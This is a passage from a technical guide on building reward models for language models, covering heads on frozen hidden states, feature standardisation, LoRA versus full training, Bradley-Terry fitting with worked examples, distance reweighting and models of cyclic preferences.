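Replacing the small network with a transformer head added 6 or 7 points, compared with 3 or 4 from pooling 50 tokens and 1 or 2 from training the backbone. The transformer head cuts the pooled vector of 2,880 numbers into segments and passes them as a short sequence through a few transformer layers. Both heads receive the same vector, so the gain comes from computing a more flexible function of it. Training the heads took less than 30 minutes on one GPU.

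Most of the correct answers were probably no, so the absolute accuracies are less impressive than they look. In Sharma and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators judged that 54 per cent of human-written questions showed effort, compared with 32 per cent of those from OpenAI's o3, 26 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 per cent from Qwen2.5-32B. The percentages for the other two criteria were similar. If the test set mixed these four sources equally, a head that always answered no would be right about 75 per cent of the time, more often than any head in the table. The test set was also small enough that the effect of training the backbone could be noise. Even if it contained all 572 questions, the accuracy on each criterion would have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points.

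### The scale of the features

Some coordinates of a hidden state vary much more than others, which matters when training penalises large weights. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 across responses and another has 0.5. For a rise of one standard deviation to increase the score by 1, the weight must be 0.02 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. A penalty on squared weights is then 0.0004 for the first and 4 for the second, ten thousand times as much. The head will therefore rely on the first coordinate even if the second is just as informative.

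Standardising removes the difference by replacing each coordinate x with

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training responses. Both coordinates now need a weight of 1. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to a linear head trained on comparisons, since it cancels in the difference vector, but dividing by the standard deviation does. It also puts different layers on the same scale when the developer joins their hidden states into one long vector.

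*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes μ and σ from the training responses alone and uses the same values for every test response. It never divides by less than 0.0001, because a coordinate that hardly varied in training could otherwise become very large on an unusual response.

Reducing the number of features can also help when comparisons are very scarce or noisy. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) add random noise during training so that the result reveals almost nothing about any one comparison. Estimating a thousand weights under that noise would take a lot of data, so they project the difference vectors onto 20 directions before fitting their linear heads. They then use the heads to label synthetic comparisons and train a policy on them. Projecting onto 10, 20 or 30 directions gave the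 policy win rates of 11.0, 11.9 and 11.5 per cent against reference answers. These differences are about as large as the spread between runs, so the exact number of directions seems to matter little.

### Adapting the backbone first: Multi-Head ProbeRM

A developer can also train the backbone on comparisons, freeze it, and then fit new heads to the improved hidden states. Wang and colleagues do this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their heads, which they call probes, score five qualities of a response: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. They train the backbone on comparisons but the heads on scores from two larger language models, the teachers.

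The first stage is ordinary reward modelling. Wang and colleagues collected comparisons from two public datasets, removed ties, duplicates and anything that overlapped with their benchmarks, and put all comparisons with the same final question in either the training set or the development set. They trained LoRA matrices and a single scoring head on the 95,017 training comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They then froze the original weights and the LoRA matrices. The final reward model does not use this scoring head.

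To build the embedding, they run the prompt and response through the frozen backbone. They keep two vectors from each of layers 10, 15, 21, 26, 31 and 36: the hidden state of the end-of-turn marker and the average hidden state over the response. They then join the 12 vectors and standardise the result, which has 12 × 2,560 = 30,720 numbers for the smaller backbone.

The comparisons don't include the targets that the heads need for each quality. To create them, Wang and colleagues first had GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, write evaluation criteria for 70 comparisons. They kept a set only if a Qwen3-8B judge using it picked the chosen response without seeing the label. They distilled the 68 sets that passed into 25 criteria, five for each quality. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash then used these criteria to score both responses in 9,400 of the training comparisons, giving each response a whole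 number from 1 to 5 on each quality. The target t is the average of the two teacher models' scores.

Each head is linear, apart from a logistic function that keeps its output between 1 and 5:

s = 1 + 4σ(w · z + b).

Training reduces the gap between s and t for each response separately, without using which response people preferred. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outlying teacher scores. Each head on the smaller backbone has 30,720 weights but only 18,800 training responses, so it could fit the teachers' scores almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to new responses. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues shrink the weights slightly at each step and keep the version of the head with the lowest loss on 600 other comparisons. The reward is the unweighted average of the five scores.

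They then removed or replaced one part at a time. The table gives the average score over four benchmarks, in per cent.

| Version | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| Five heads on the original backbone, without LoRA | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| LoRA and its own scoring head, without teacher scores | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| End-of-turn marker only | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Average over the response only | 64.0 | 65.9 |
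| Last layer only | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| One head, trained on the average of the five targets | 65.9 | 67.0 |

Adapting the backbone added 1.3 points to the smaller model and 2.1 to the larger. The teacher scores helped more. Even on the original backbone, heads trained on them beat the LoRA reward model by about 3.5 points, although the LoRA model learned from ten times as many comparisons. The two learned from different labels, so this doesn't show that a head is better than LoRA. Separating the effects would require a head trained on the 95,017 comparisons with the original backbone, which Wang and colleagues' table doesn't include.

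The end-of-turn marker did better than the average over the response, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse. The LoRA stage is a likely reason, because training a reward model normally improves the last token's hidden state at the last layer most directly. This would also explain why using only the last layer lost less than a point here but much more in Li and colleagues' test, where the backbone had not been trained on preferences.

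Fitting five heads instead of one improved the ranking by only 0.2 and 1.1 points, and there is a mathematical reason to expect a small gain. In least-squares regression, the fitted weights are w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀt, where Z holds the features of all responses. The weights are linear in the targets t, so averaging five fitted heads gives exactly the head fitted to the average target. Wang and colleagues' heads differ from this only through the logistic function, the loss and the separate choice of when to stop training. The main benefit of five heads is that a developer can see why a response scored badly.

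That diagnosis works better for some qualities than others. Wang and colleagues had a language model damage 200 good responses in one quality at a time, had people check the edits, and scored the responses before and after. Whichever quality was damaged, its own score fell the most on average. But the clarity score fell by 0.93 points when clarity was damaged, while the accuracy score fell by only 0.15 when errors were introduced. Damaging clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.86. A factual error therefore lowers a response's total score much less than poor organisation does.

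The larger version of the complete model agreed with schoolteachers on 64.4 per cent of 1,000 comparisons of educational answers, against 56.5 per cent for Skywork-8B, the best of the other reward models tested. Skywork-8B was ahead on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, by 71.5 to 69.5. Scoring all four benchmarks took the larger version 33 minutes on two GPUs, while a judge of the same size that wrote out its evaluations took more than 11 hours.

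### When training the backbone pays

The effect of training the backbone depends on the number of comparisons. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measured this with Google's small Gemma-2B model on up to 400,000 comparisons. One reward model had a frozen backbone and a small network as its head. Another also trained the backbone, using LoRA of rank 32 in the two larger runs and probably in the smallest. A third added an extra loss to preserve the hidden states. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. Unified-Feedback tests the models on familiar data, from the same collection as the training data. HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which covers human preferences between chatbot answers, test them on unfamiliar data.

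| Comparisons | Test | Frozen | Trained | Trained with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
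| | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model beat ordinary training by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and tied on MT-Bench, but was behind on the familiar test. By 40,000 comparisons, it was behind on all three. Between 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons, its accuracy on the familiar test did not improve, while the trained backbone gained another 3.3 points. The frozen model was therefore limited there by the embedding, or possibly the size of the head, rather than by a shortage of labels.

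### How a random head can damage the backbone

Yang, Ding and colleagues explain the loss on unfamiliar prompts by feature distortion, a problem that Ananya Kumar and others had described in 2022 for image models. It starts with the new head, whose weights w are random. For a linear head, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the embedding of the chosen response is

−σ(−margin) · w.

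Gradient descent pushes the chosen response's embedding in the direction w and the rejected response's embedding in the opposite direction. Early in training, the margin is near zero, so the factor σ(−margin) is about a half, and w is still mostly random. The backbone therefore gets a strong push in an arbitrary direction.

For example, an embedding might have two numbers, the first measuring accuracy and the second formality. People prefer accurate answers, so the ideal head is (1, 0). If the random head starts at (0, 1), training the backbone raises the second number for chosen responses and lowers it for rejected ones, so that number comes to predict people's choices on prompts like those in training. On unfamiliar prompts, it may still measure formality, in which case the reward model would score formal answers higher. If the backbone had stayed frozen, the head would have had to move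 toward (1, 0) instead.

The results fit this explanation, but ordinary overfitting to 8,000 comparisons could produce the same pattern. One way to check is to fit the head with the backbone frozen, then unfreeze the backbone. If the randomly initialized head is the cause, most of the damage should disappear.

### Protecting the hidden states

Yang, Ding and colleagues' remedy is to make the backbone keep its ability to write text while it learns to score. They keep the original output layer, which turns hidden states into next-token probabilities, alongside the new head, and train both on the loss

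(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss.

The simplest text loss also worked best with limited data. It is −log σ(β log π(chosen response)), where π(chosen response) is the probability the model gives that response and β is 0.1. The loss falls as this probability rises. The weight α is only 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear head.

Yang, Ding and colleagues motivate this by imagining a policy that favors responses the reward model overrates, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best such policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Training the reward model to do well against this policy leads to the usual reward loss plus terms that depend on the policy's probabilities for the responses in the data. They replace the imagined policy with the backbone's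 own output layer. This layer has no fixed relation to the scores, so the derivation suggests the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

With 40,000 comparisons, the protected model did better on both unfamiliar tests than ordinary training did with 400,000. At 400,000, protection added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on the familiar test, as expected if it mainly prevents distortion. With only 8,000 comparisons, the protected model also beat the frozen head on all three tests. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, a protected 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 comparisons scored 79.5 with a linear head and 77.6 with a small network as the head. The head's flexibility evidently matters less when the backbone can adapt to it.

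Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, protect the backbone more directly by adding the penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ holds the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training. This penalty pulls the weights back toward their starting values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero and gradually erases what the model learned in pretraining. They needed the penalty because their 551-million-parameter model both writes the responses and scores them, so damage to the hidden states would also make the responses worse.

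A reward head can also take its weights from the model's output layer instead of starting from random ones. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) ranks products for online shoppers with a model that already answers yes or no to whether a product fits a query. If the answer is one of these two words, the probability of yes is σ((u_yes − u_no) · h), where u_yes and u_no are the output layer's weights for the two words and h is the last hidden state. This is a linear head on h whose weights are meaningful before any training on preferences. Xue and colleagues trained the model further on comparisons labelled by language models, and it outperformed the original model, but they did not test whether the ready-made head was the reason.

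### LoRA or full training

None of these studies compares LoRA with full training on the same backbone and the same preference data, so the choice between them rests mainly on memory and training time. Full training with the common Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 gigabytes, not counting the hidden states that training also stores. LoRA with 40 million trained parameters needs about 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights and 0.6 for the trained parameters, their gradients and their running averages. It saves much less time than memory, because every training step still runs forwards and backwards through the whole model. Yang, Ding and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours to train the 2-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 40,000 comparisons, and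 94 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The 8,000-comparison run probably used LoRA. If it did, LoRA's small number of parameters was not enough to protect the backbone from distortion.

Full training can produce strong reward models when data are plentiful. Yang, Ding and colleagues used the text loss to train all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a public dataset of about 700,000 comparisons. The model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same backbone and data. They made only one pass through the data, rather than the two they used with LoRA, because full training overfits more easily. In the image experiments, training the whole generator instead of a head raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points on four benchmarks.

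### What a frozen backbone saves

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that researchers should do much more of their reward-model work with stored embeddings. They timed training on 10,000 samples plus evaluation on 4,000. A small network on stored embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while Gemma-2B with LoRA took 4,755 seconds on a GPU, about 170 times as long. The 28 seconds exclude computing the embeddings, which takes one forward pass over each text, perhaps a third to a half of the work of one training pass. If the policy is also the backbone, it already computes the hidden states while generating the text.

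Reusing stored embeddings saves the most computation when there are many heads to test. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 reward models in less than a day on one server without GPUs. Testing a head in best-of-500 sampling on 2,000 prompts meant scoring a million stored embeddings, which took about a minute. They estimate that a 2-billion-parameter reward model would need more than 100 GPU hours for a similar test.

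To compare accuracy, they drew prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and took labels from published reward models, adding errors more often when two responses were close in quality. The share of wrong labels ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent, and the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000. The small heads used embeddings from Gemma-2B and beat a fully trained GPT-2, a much older language model, in every setting. They also matched or beat Gemma-2B with LoRA when labels were few or often wrong. With more and better labels, the small heads did about as well as LoRA on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness. The small heads' results also varied less from run to run.

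This agrees with the 8,000-comparison result of Yang, Ding and colleagues. A more flexible model can learn more from good labels but can also learn more of the labeling errors. The labels in Sun and colleagues' tests came from other language models, though, and human preferences may be harder to predict from stored embeddings. Sun and colleagues also concede that cheaper computing could eventually remove the reason for using embeddings.

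### A better backbone or more training

A developer with a fixed budget may get better results from a stronger frozen backbone than from training a weaker one. On Anthropic's human comparisons, Gao and Yang's linear model was right 66 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for a fully trained GPT-2. The linear model used embeddings from a separate model built to represent the meaning of sentences, so the gap reflects the better representation as well as the smaller amount of training. A frozen backbone does not guarantee good results, though, as the weaker head in *OR Else* shows.

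The image experiments show the same trade-off within one family of models. On four benchmarks, a head of about 10 million parameters on the frozen 8.1-billion-parameter generator scored 57.5, 60.9, 78.0 and 72.3 per cent. Fully training a 2.5-billion-parameter version gave similar scores of 57.9, 60.9, 79.7 and 71.5 per cent. The frozen model still takes more compute to run, because every image passes through three times as many parameters.

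The backbone also affects which mistakes a reward model makes. Yang, Ma and colleagues compared their fully trained image reward model with HPSv3, which learned from the same mixture of comparisons but has a backbone that describes images instead of generating them. The two models' accuracies were within 2 points of each other on all four benchmarks, but different faults appeared when the researchers optimised an image generator against each model for long enough. HPSv3 led to excessive contrast and saturated colours, while the researchers' own model led to muted colours, stray faces and images that followed the prompt less closely.

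### Matching the choice to the job

The table below gives starting points based on these results. The numbers of comparisons are rough, because they come mostly from Gemma-2B, and a stronger backbone would probably shift them. In every case, a head on the frozen backbone is worth fitting first, since it takes minutes and provides a baseline for judging how much the more compute-intensive options add. The last row follows Xue and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model on comparisons and then trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to reproduce its scores.

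| Comparisons | Computing budget | Use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds to a few thousand, or many wrong labels | A processor, once the embeddings exist | Ranking responses, or testing many methods | Frozen backbone with a small head, and a layer chosen on held-out comparisons |
| About 8,000 to 40,000 | One GPU for a day or two | Prompts unlike those in training | LoRA with a text loss |
| Hundreds of thousands | One GPU for weeks, or several for days | General scoring | LoRA with a text loss |
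| Hundreds of thousands | A server with several large GPUs | A single reward model for heavy use | Full training for one pass, with a text loss |
| Tens of thousands, plus scores from a strong teacher model | One or two GPUs | Separate scores for several qualities | LoRA, then a frozen backbone with one linear head per quality |
| Any number | Almost nothing to spare for scoring | Best-of-n sampling from the developer's own policy | A head on the policy's own hidden states |
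| Tens of thousands or more | Large for training, small for scoring | Ranking very many items quickly | A large trained model whose scores then train a small one |

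## Fitting the head

Fitting a linear head to stored embeddings takes a few lines of code. A small example worked by hand shows why the weights need a penalty and why some comparisons influence them more than others.

### Logistic regression on difference vectors

With a linear head, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression whose features are the entries of the difference vector d. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and passing the sum through the logistic function σ. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is therefore σ(w · d), where w is the vector of weights. Springall proposed this form of the model in 1973, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*.

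The head must leave out the intercept, the constant that ordinary logistic regression adds to the sum. Swapping the two responses turns d into −d and should turn a probability of p into 1 − p, but an intercept would prevent this. A large intercept could also predict every outcome even if w were zero, because each row is a chosen embedding minus a rejected one and so every outcome is "yes". Some software cannot fit data with only one outcome. The developer can then reverse the sign of half the difference vectors and label those rows "no", which leaves the loss unchanged.

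For one comparison, the loss is −log σ(m), where m = w · d is the margin. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)). The gradient of the margin with respect to w is d. Multiplying the two gives

gradient = −(1 − σ(w · d)) · d.

Gradient descent adds a multiple of d to the weights, which raises the weights of features that are stronger in the chosen response and lowers those of features that are stronger in the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(w · d) is the probability the head assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.02 at a margin of 4, 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.98 at a margin of −4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as a built-in focus on hard examples, but wrongly places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores. For the same d, a badly misranked pair has nearly twice the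 gradient of a tied one.

### Two steps by hand

In a small example, three comparisons have difference vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the weights w start at zero, and the step size is 1. All three margins are zero, so each factor is 0.5. The average of the difference vectors is (2/3, 2/3), and half of that is (1/3, 1/3), which becomes the new w. The margins are now 2/3, 2/3 and 0.

| Difference vector | Probability at the start | After one step | After two steps |
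|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mean loss | 0.693 | 0.507 | 0.411 |

The first step doesn't help the third pair, because the first feature counts against its chosen response exactly as much as the second counts for it. In the second step, the third pair's factor is still 0.50, while the factor for the other two has dropped to 0.34, so the third pair has more influence. The weights move to (0.51, 0.61), which orders all three pairs correctly.

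The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, whatever the starting weights. Its Hessian for one comparison is p(1 − p) · d dᵀ, so its curvature is never negative in any direction. This Hessian is the same matrix as the Fisher information used to choose pairs.

### Why the weights need a penalty

The weights (1, 2) give the three pairs margins of 2, 3 and 1, so they also order every pair correctly. The mean loss is 0.163. Multiplying the weights by 5 lowers the loss to 0.002, and multiplying by 10 lowers it to 0.00002. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. The predicted probabilities approach 100 per cent, although three labels are too few to justify such confidence.

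Data are called separable if some set of weights orders every comparison correctly, and they usually are when the embedding has more dimensions than there are comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons and 2,048 dimensions, for example, requiring a margin of exactly 1 on every comparison gives 1,000 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. These equations have infinitely many solutions unless some difference vectors are linear combinations of others. This holds even if the labels are random, because reversing a label only changes the sign of its difference vector d. Perfect accuracy on the training comparisons is therefore no evidence that the head has learned anything.

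Contradictory labels can stop the growth. If two people label the same pair in opposite ways, the data contain both d and −d, and no weights give both a positive margin. Sun, Shen and Ton mention a related 2023 finding by Azar and others that direct preference optimisation can overfit badly when the sampled preferences are deterministic.

The standard remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the mean loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Growing weights can reduce the loss only to zero, while the penalty keeps rising, so the total has a lowest point. There is only one, because the penalty curves upwards in every direction. For the three pairs, the solutions are:

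| λ | Weights | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.67, 1.43) | 0.79, 0.89, 0.68 |
| 0.01 | (1.33, 3.54) | 0.93, 0.99, 0.90 |
| 0 | No finite solution | All approach 1 |

The penalty also changes the direction of w. The second weight is 2.1 times the first when λ is 0.1, and 2.7 times when it is 0.01, so the two heads can rank new responses differently. A developer should therefore choose λ using comparisons left out of training. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the weights have less time to grow. Wang and colleagues tried two strengths of weight decay for their heads, 0.0001 and 0.01, with each of three learning rates. In Bayesian terms, the L2 penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are small, and a Bayesian head keeps a range of plausible weights.

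### Pairs that are far apart

The length of the gradient is (1 − σ(w · d)) · ‖d‖. If the head is equally wrong about two pairs, and one has a difference vector ten times as long, that pair moves the weights ten times as far. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this biases training against fine distinctions. For example, a refusal and a harmful answer have very different embeddings, whereas a correct program and a copy with one logical error have nearly the same embedding. So the second pair has little influence, even when the reward model ranks it wrongly.

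Xie and colleagues measured the effect on RewardBench. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with the distance between the embeddings. Reasoning pairs had the closest embeddings and the smallest gradients on average. The formula is exact for a linear head. For the backbone, which they also trained, distance gives only an upper bound on the gradient, and the bound assumes that the embeddings change smoothly with the backbone's weights.

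Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by

μ / (‖d‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distances and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Close pairs count for more and distant pairs for less, while the average weight stays near 1. In the worked example, using the average length of 1.61 for μ, the first step would lead to weights of (0.27, 0.38) instead of (0.33, 0.33). The third pair would have a positive margin after one step.

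Xie and colleagues trained two backbones on each of two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone and data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
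| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gains are mostly in reasoning, as the explanation predicts. In the last setting, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. The method also improved best-of-n selection with up to 402 responses, as scored by a larger reward model. But when a fixed constant replaced the running average, the first model's average score fell to 67.8, well below its score with the ordinary loss, because the scale of the embeddings drifted during training.

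With a frozen backbone, the distances never change, so the developer can compute μ once, but the case for reweighting is weaker. If the Bradley–Terry model with a linear head were exactly right, the ordinary loss would use the comparisons efficiently. Long difference vectors should then have more influence because they provide more information about the weights, and reweighting would only make the estimate noisier. In practice the model is never exactly right, and reweighting favours a head that does better on close pairs. It is worth testing when close pairs matter most, such as pairs of correct and subtly wrong code.

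### Small networks and boosted trees

A linear head gives each feature the same weight on every prompt. But people may want formality in a legal letter and not in a chat with a friend. A linear head can capture this preference only if the embedding already has a feature for something like whether the formality suits the prompt. A small neural network can learn the preference from separate features for formality and type of prompt.

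The network has many more parameters to fit than a linear head. Sun and colleagues, in *Reusing Embeddings*, describe a typical three-layer network with 2,048 inputs and 256 hidden units per layer, which has just under 600,000 parameters. A linear head on the same embedding has 2,048. The network's loss is also not convex, so two runs from different random starting weights can produce different heads.

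Boosted trees are a third option. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about single features, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. LightGBM, a common program for boosted trees, trained in 8 seconds in Sun and colleagues' timing test, compared with 28 for the network. Boosted-tree scores change in jumps, so two similar responses can get exactly the same score, which makes it harder to choose the best of 500. Standard tree software also needs a target for each response, but the Bradley–Terry loss depends on two responses at once.

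Evidence is mixed on whether networks beat linear heads. More flexible heads helped considerably in the peer-review experiment on a frozen backbone, but a linear head did slightly better than a small network when Yang, Ding and colleagues also trained the backbone. A developer can fit a linear head first and switch to a network only if it does better on held-out comparisons.

### Why so few comparisons can be enough

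The Bradley–Terry model was designed for players who meet many times. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but N responses compared once each provide only N/2. A reward model can still work because it scores all responses with the same weights, so each comparison also affects the scores of other responses.

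Sun, Shen and Ton prove that this works for neural networks on fixed embeddings. As the number of comparisons n grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the score differences approach the true differences over most of the embedding space. The theorem assumes that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, that few comparisons have near-certain outcomes, and that the network is suitably large and training nearly reaches the lowest possible loss. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound on the error shrinks like

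n^(−a/(a + D)),

where D is the number of dimensions and a is larger for smoother score functions. With 2,048 dimensions and a = 4, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving the bound would take about 10^154 times as many comparisons. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it can't explain why 10,000 comparisons are often enough. Real preferences probably depend on far fewer directions in the embedding. If the true score is linear, classical statistics gives a much better rate, with an expected excess loss of roughly D/(2n), or 0.026 for 40,000 comparisons.

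The theory gives another reason to compare responses of similar quality, because the margin is hard to estimate from labels on lopsided pairs. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.009 changes the margin by only 0.04, but an error of the same size, from 0.99 to 0.999, changes it by 2.3.

### Ranking needs only the order

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the choice. Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities, and that the Bradley–Terry loss is only one way to learn the order. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, because stretching the gaps between scores changes the best policy even if the order stays the same.

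Another way to fit the head is to split each comparison into two examples, labeling the chosen response "win" and the rejected one "loss". Any ordinary classifier, including boosted trees, can then learn to predict wins from single embeddings, and its log odds serve as the score. The classifier estimates the chance that a response beats a random opponent. If the opponents are other responses to the same prompt, this chance rises with the true score, so a perfect classifier would order the responses correctly.

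The split loses information. Suppose an easy prompt has responses of quality 9 and 8, and a hard prompt has responses of quality 3 and 2. The response of quality 8 is labeled a loser and the one of quality 3 a winner. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem by comparing responses within each prompt, whereas the classifier has to learn from the embedding that the two prompts differ.

Sun, Shen and Ton compared classifiers with a Bradley–Terry network in more than 12,000 runs. They used responses from six language models, embeddings from Gemma 2B, and labels from published reward models, with simulated errors added to the labels. They judged each head by the quality of the responses it chose in best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels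 were wrong.

Human labels probably have more errors than that. If every pair had a correct answer and the InstructGPT labellers erred independently, their 73 per cent agreement would mean each was wrong about 16 per cent of the time. But Sun, Shen and Ton used the same network settings throughout, so a stronger penalty might have helped the Bradley–Terry network with noisy labels. Another option is to use a loss that corrects for wrong labels.

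In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better heads than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was large when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and small when they were the best and worst of ten. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), the longer version of the paper, explains that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated labeller made fewer mistakes. In its calculation, raising the variance of the quality scores from 1 to 10 raised the share of correct labels from 67 to 84 per cent. As in the active-selection experiments, the gain might be smaller with human labellers.

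### Preferences that go in circles

A single score can't represent a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a short vector for each response. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log odds that i beats j are

s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

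Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. If every b equals 1, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the vectors instead lie on a circle of radius 1 at angles θ, the formula becomes sin(θ_j − θ_i). With A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70 per cent.

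Longer vectors contain several such pairs of numbers. The model adds up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough of these pairs, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses. It still processes each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together requires a separate pass for every pair of responses. To choose among n responses, a developer can average each one's log odds against all the others.

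Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example preferring A to B for honesty but B to C for helpfulness. Their model got every test comparison right, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50 to 63 per cent right. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67 per cent. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not how common they are in real preferences. The datasets had only 216 to 363 items each, and the test comparisons came from the same data as the training comparisons.

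On RewardBench, the new model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a Gemma 2B backbone, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the Gemma gain may come from a weak baseline, since Xie and colleagues got 78.6 per cent from the ordinary loss with the same backbone and a similar set of 80,000 comparisons. Policies trained with the new model wrote longer answers. In the final round with the 2-billion-parameter models, the new model's policy won 48.3 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the Bradley–Terry policy won 44.2. After a correction for length, the new model's policy had a win rate of 37.7 per cent and the Bradley–Terry policy 42.2.

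Zhang and colleagues trained the whole backbone, but the same formula works on frozen embeddings, with two linear heads computing a and b. The loss then depends on both embeddings, not just their difference, and is no longer convex. A single score is the simpler choice for most uses, unless the data contain clear cycles.

### From stored embeddings to scores

The pseudocode below fits a penalised linear head. Each row of `chosen` and `rejected` holds the embedding of one response, and the validation comparisons come from different prompts.

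```
scale = standard deviation of each feature over all training responses
scale = max(scale, 0.0001)
D = (chosen - rejected) / scale

for penalty in [0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1]:
    w = zeros(number of features)
    repeat until the gradient is close to zero:
        wrong = 1 - sigmoid(D @ w)
        gradient = -mean over rows(wrong * D) + penalty * w
        w = w - step_size * gradient
    measure the Bradley-Terry loss on the validation comparisons

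w = the weights with the lowest validation loss

scores = (new_embeddings / scale) @ w
best = the response with the highest score for each prompt
```

The step size must be small enough for the loss to fall steadily. A library's logistic regression function can replace the inner loop. *Reusing Embeddings* follows the same sequence with a small network. At two bytes per number, the training embeddings for 10 responses to each of 40,000 prompts take about 1.6 gigabytes. The million test embeddings take 4.1 gigabytes, so both sets fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

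## Giving each person their own head

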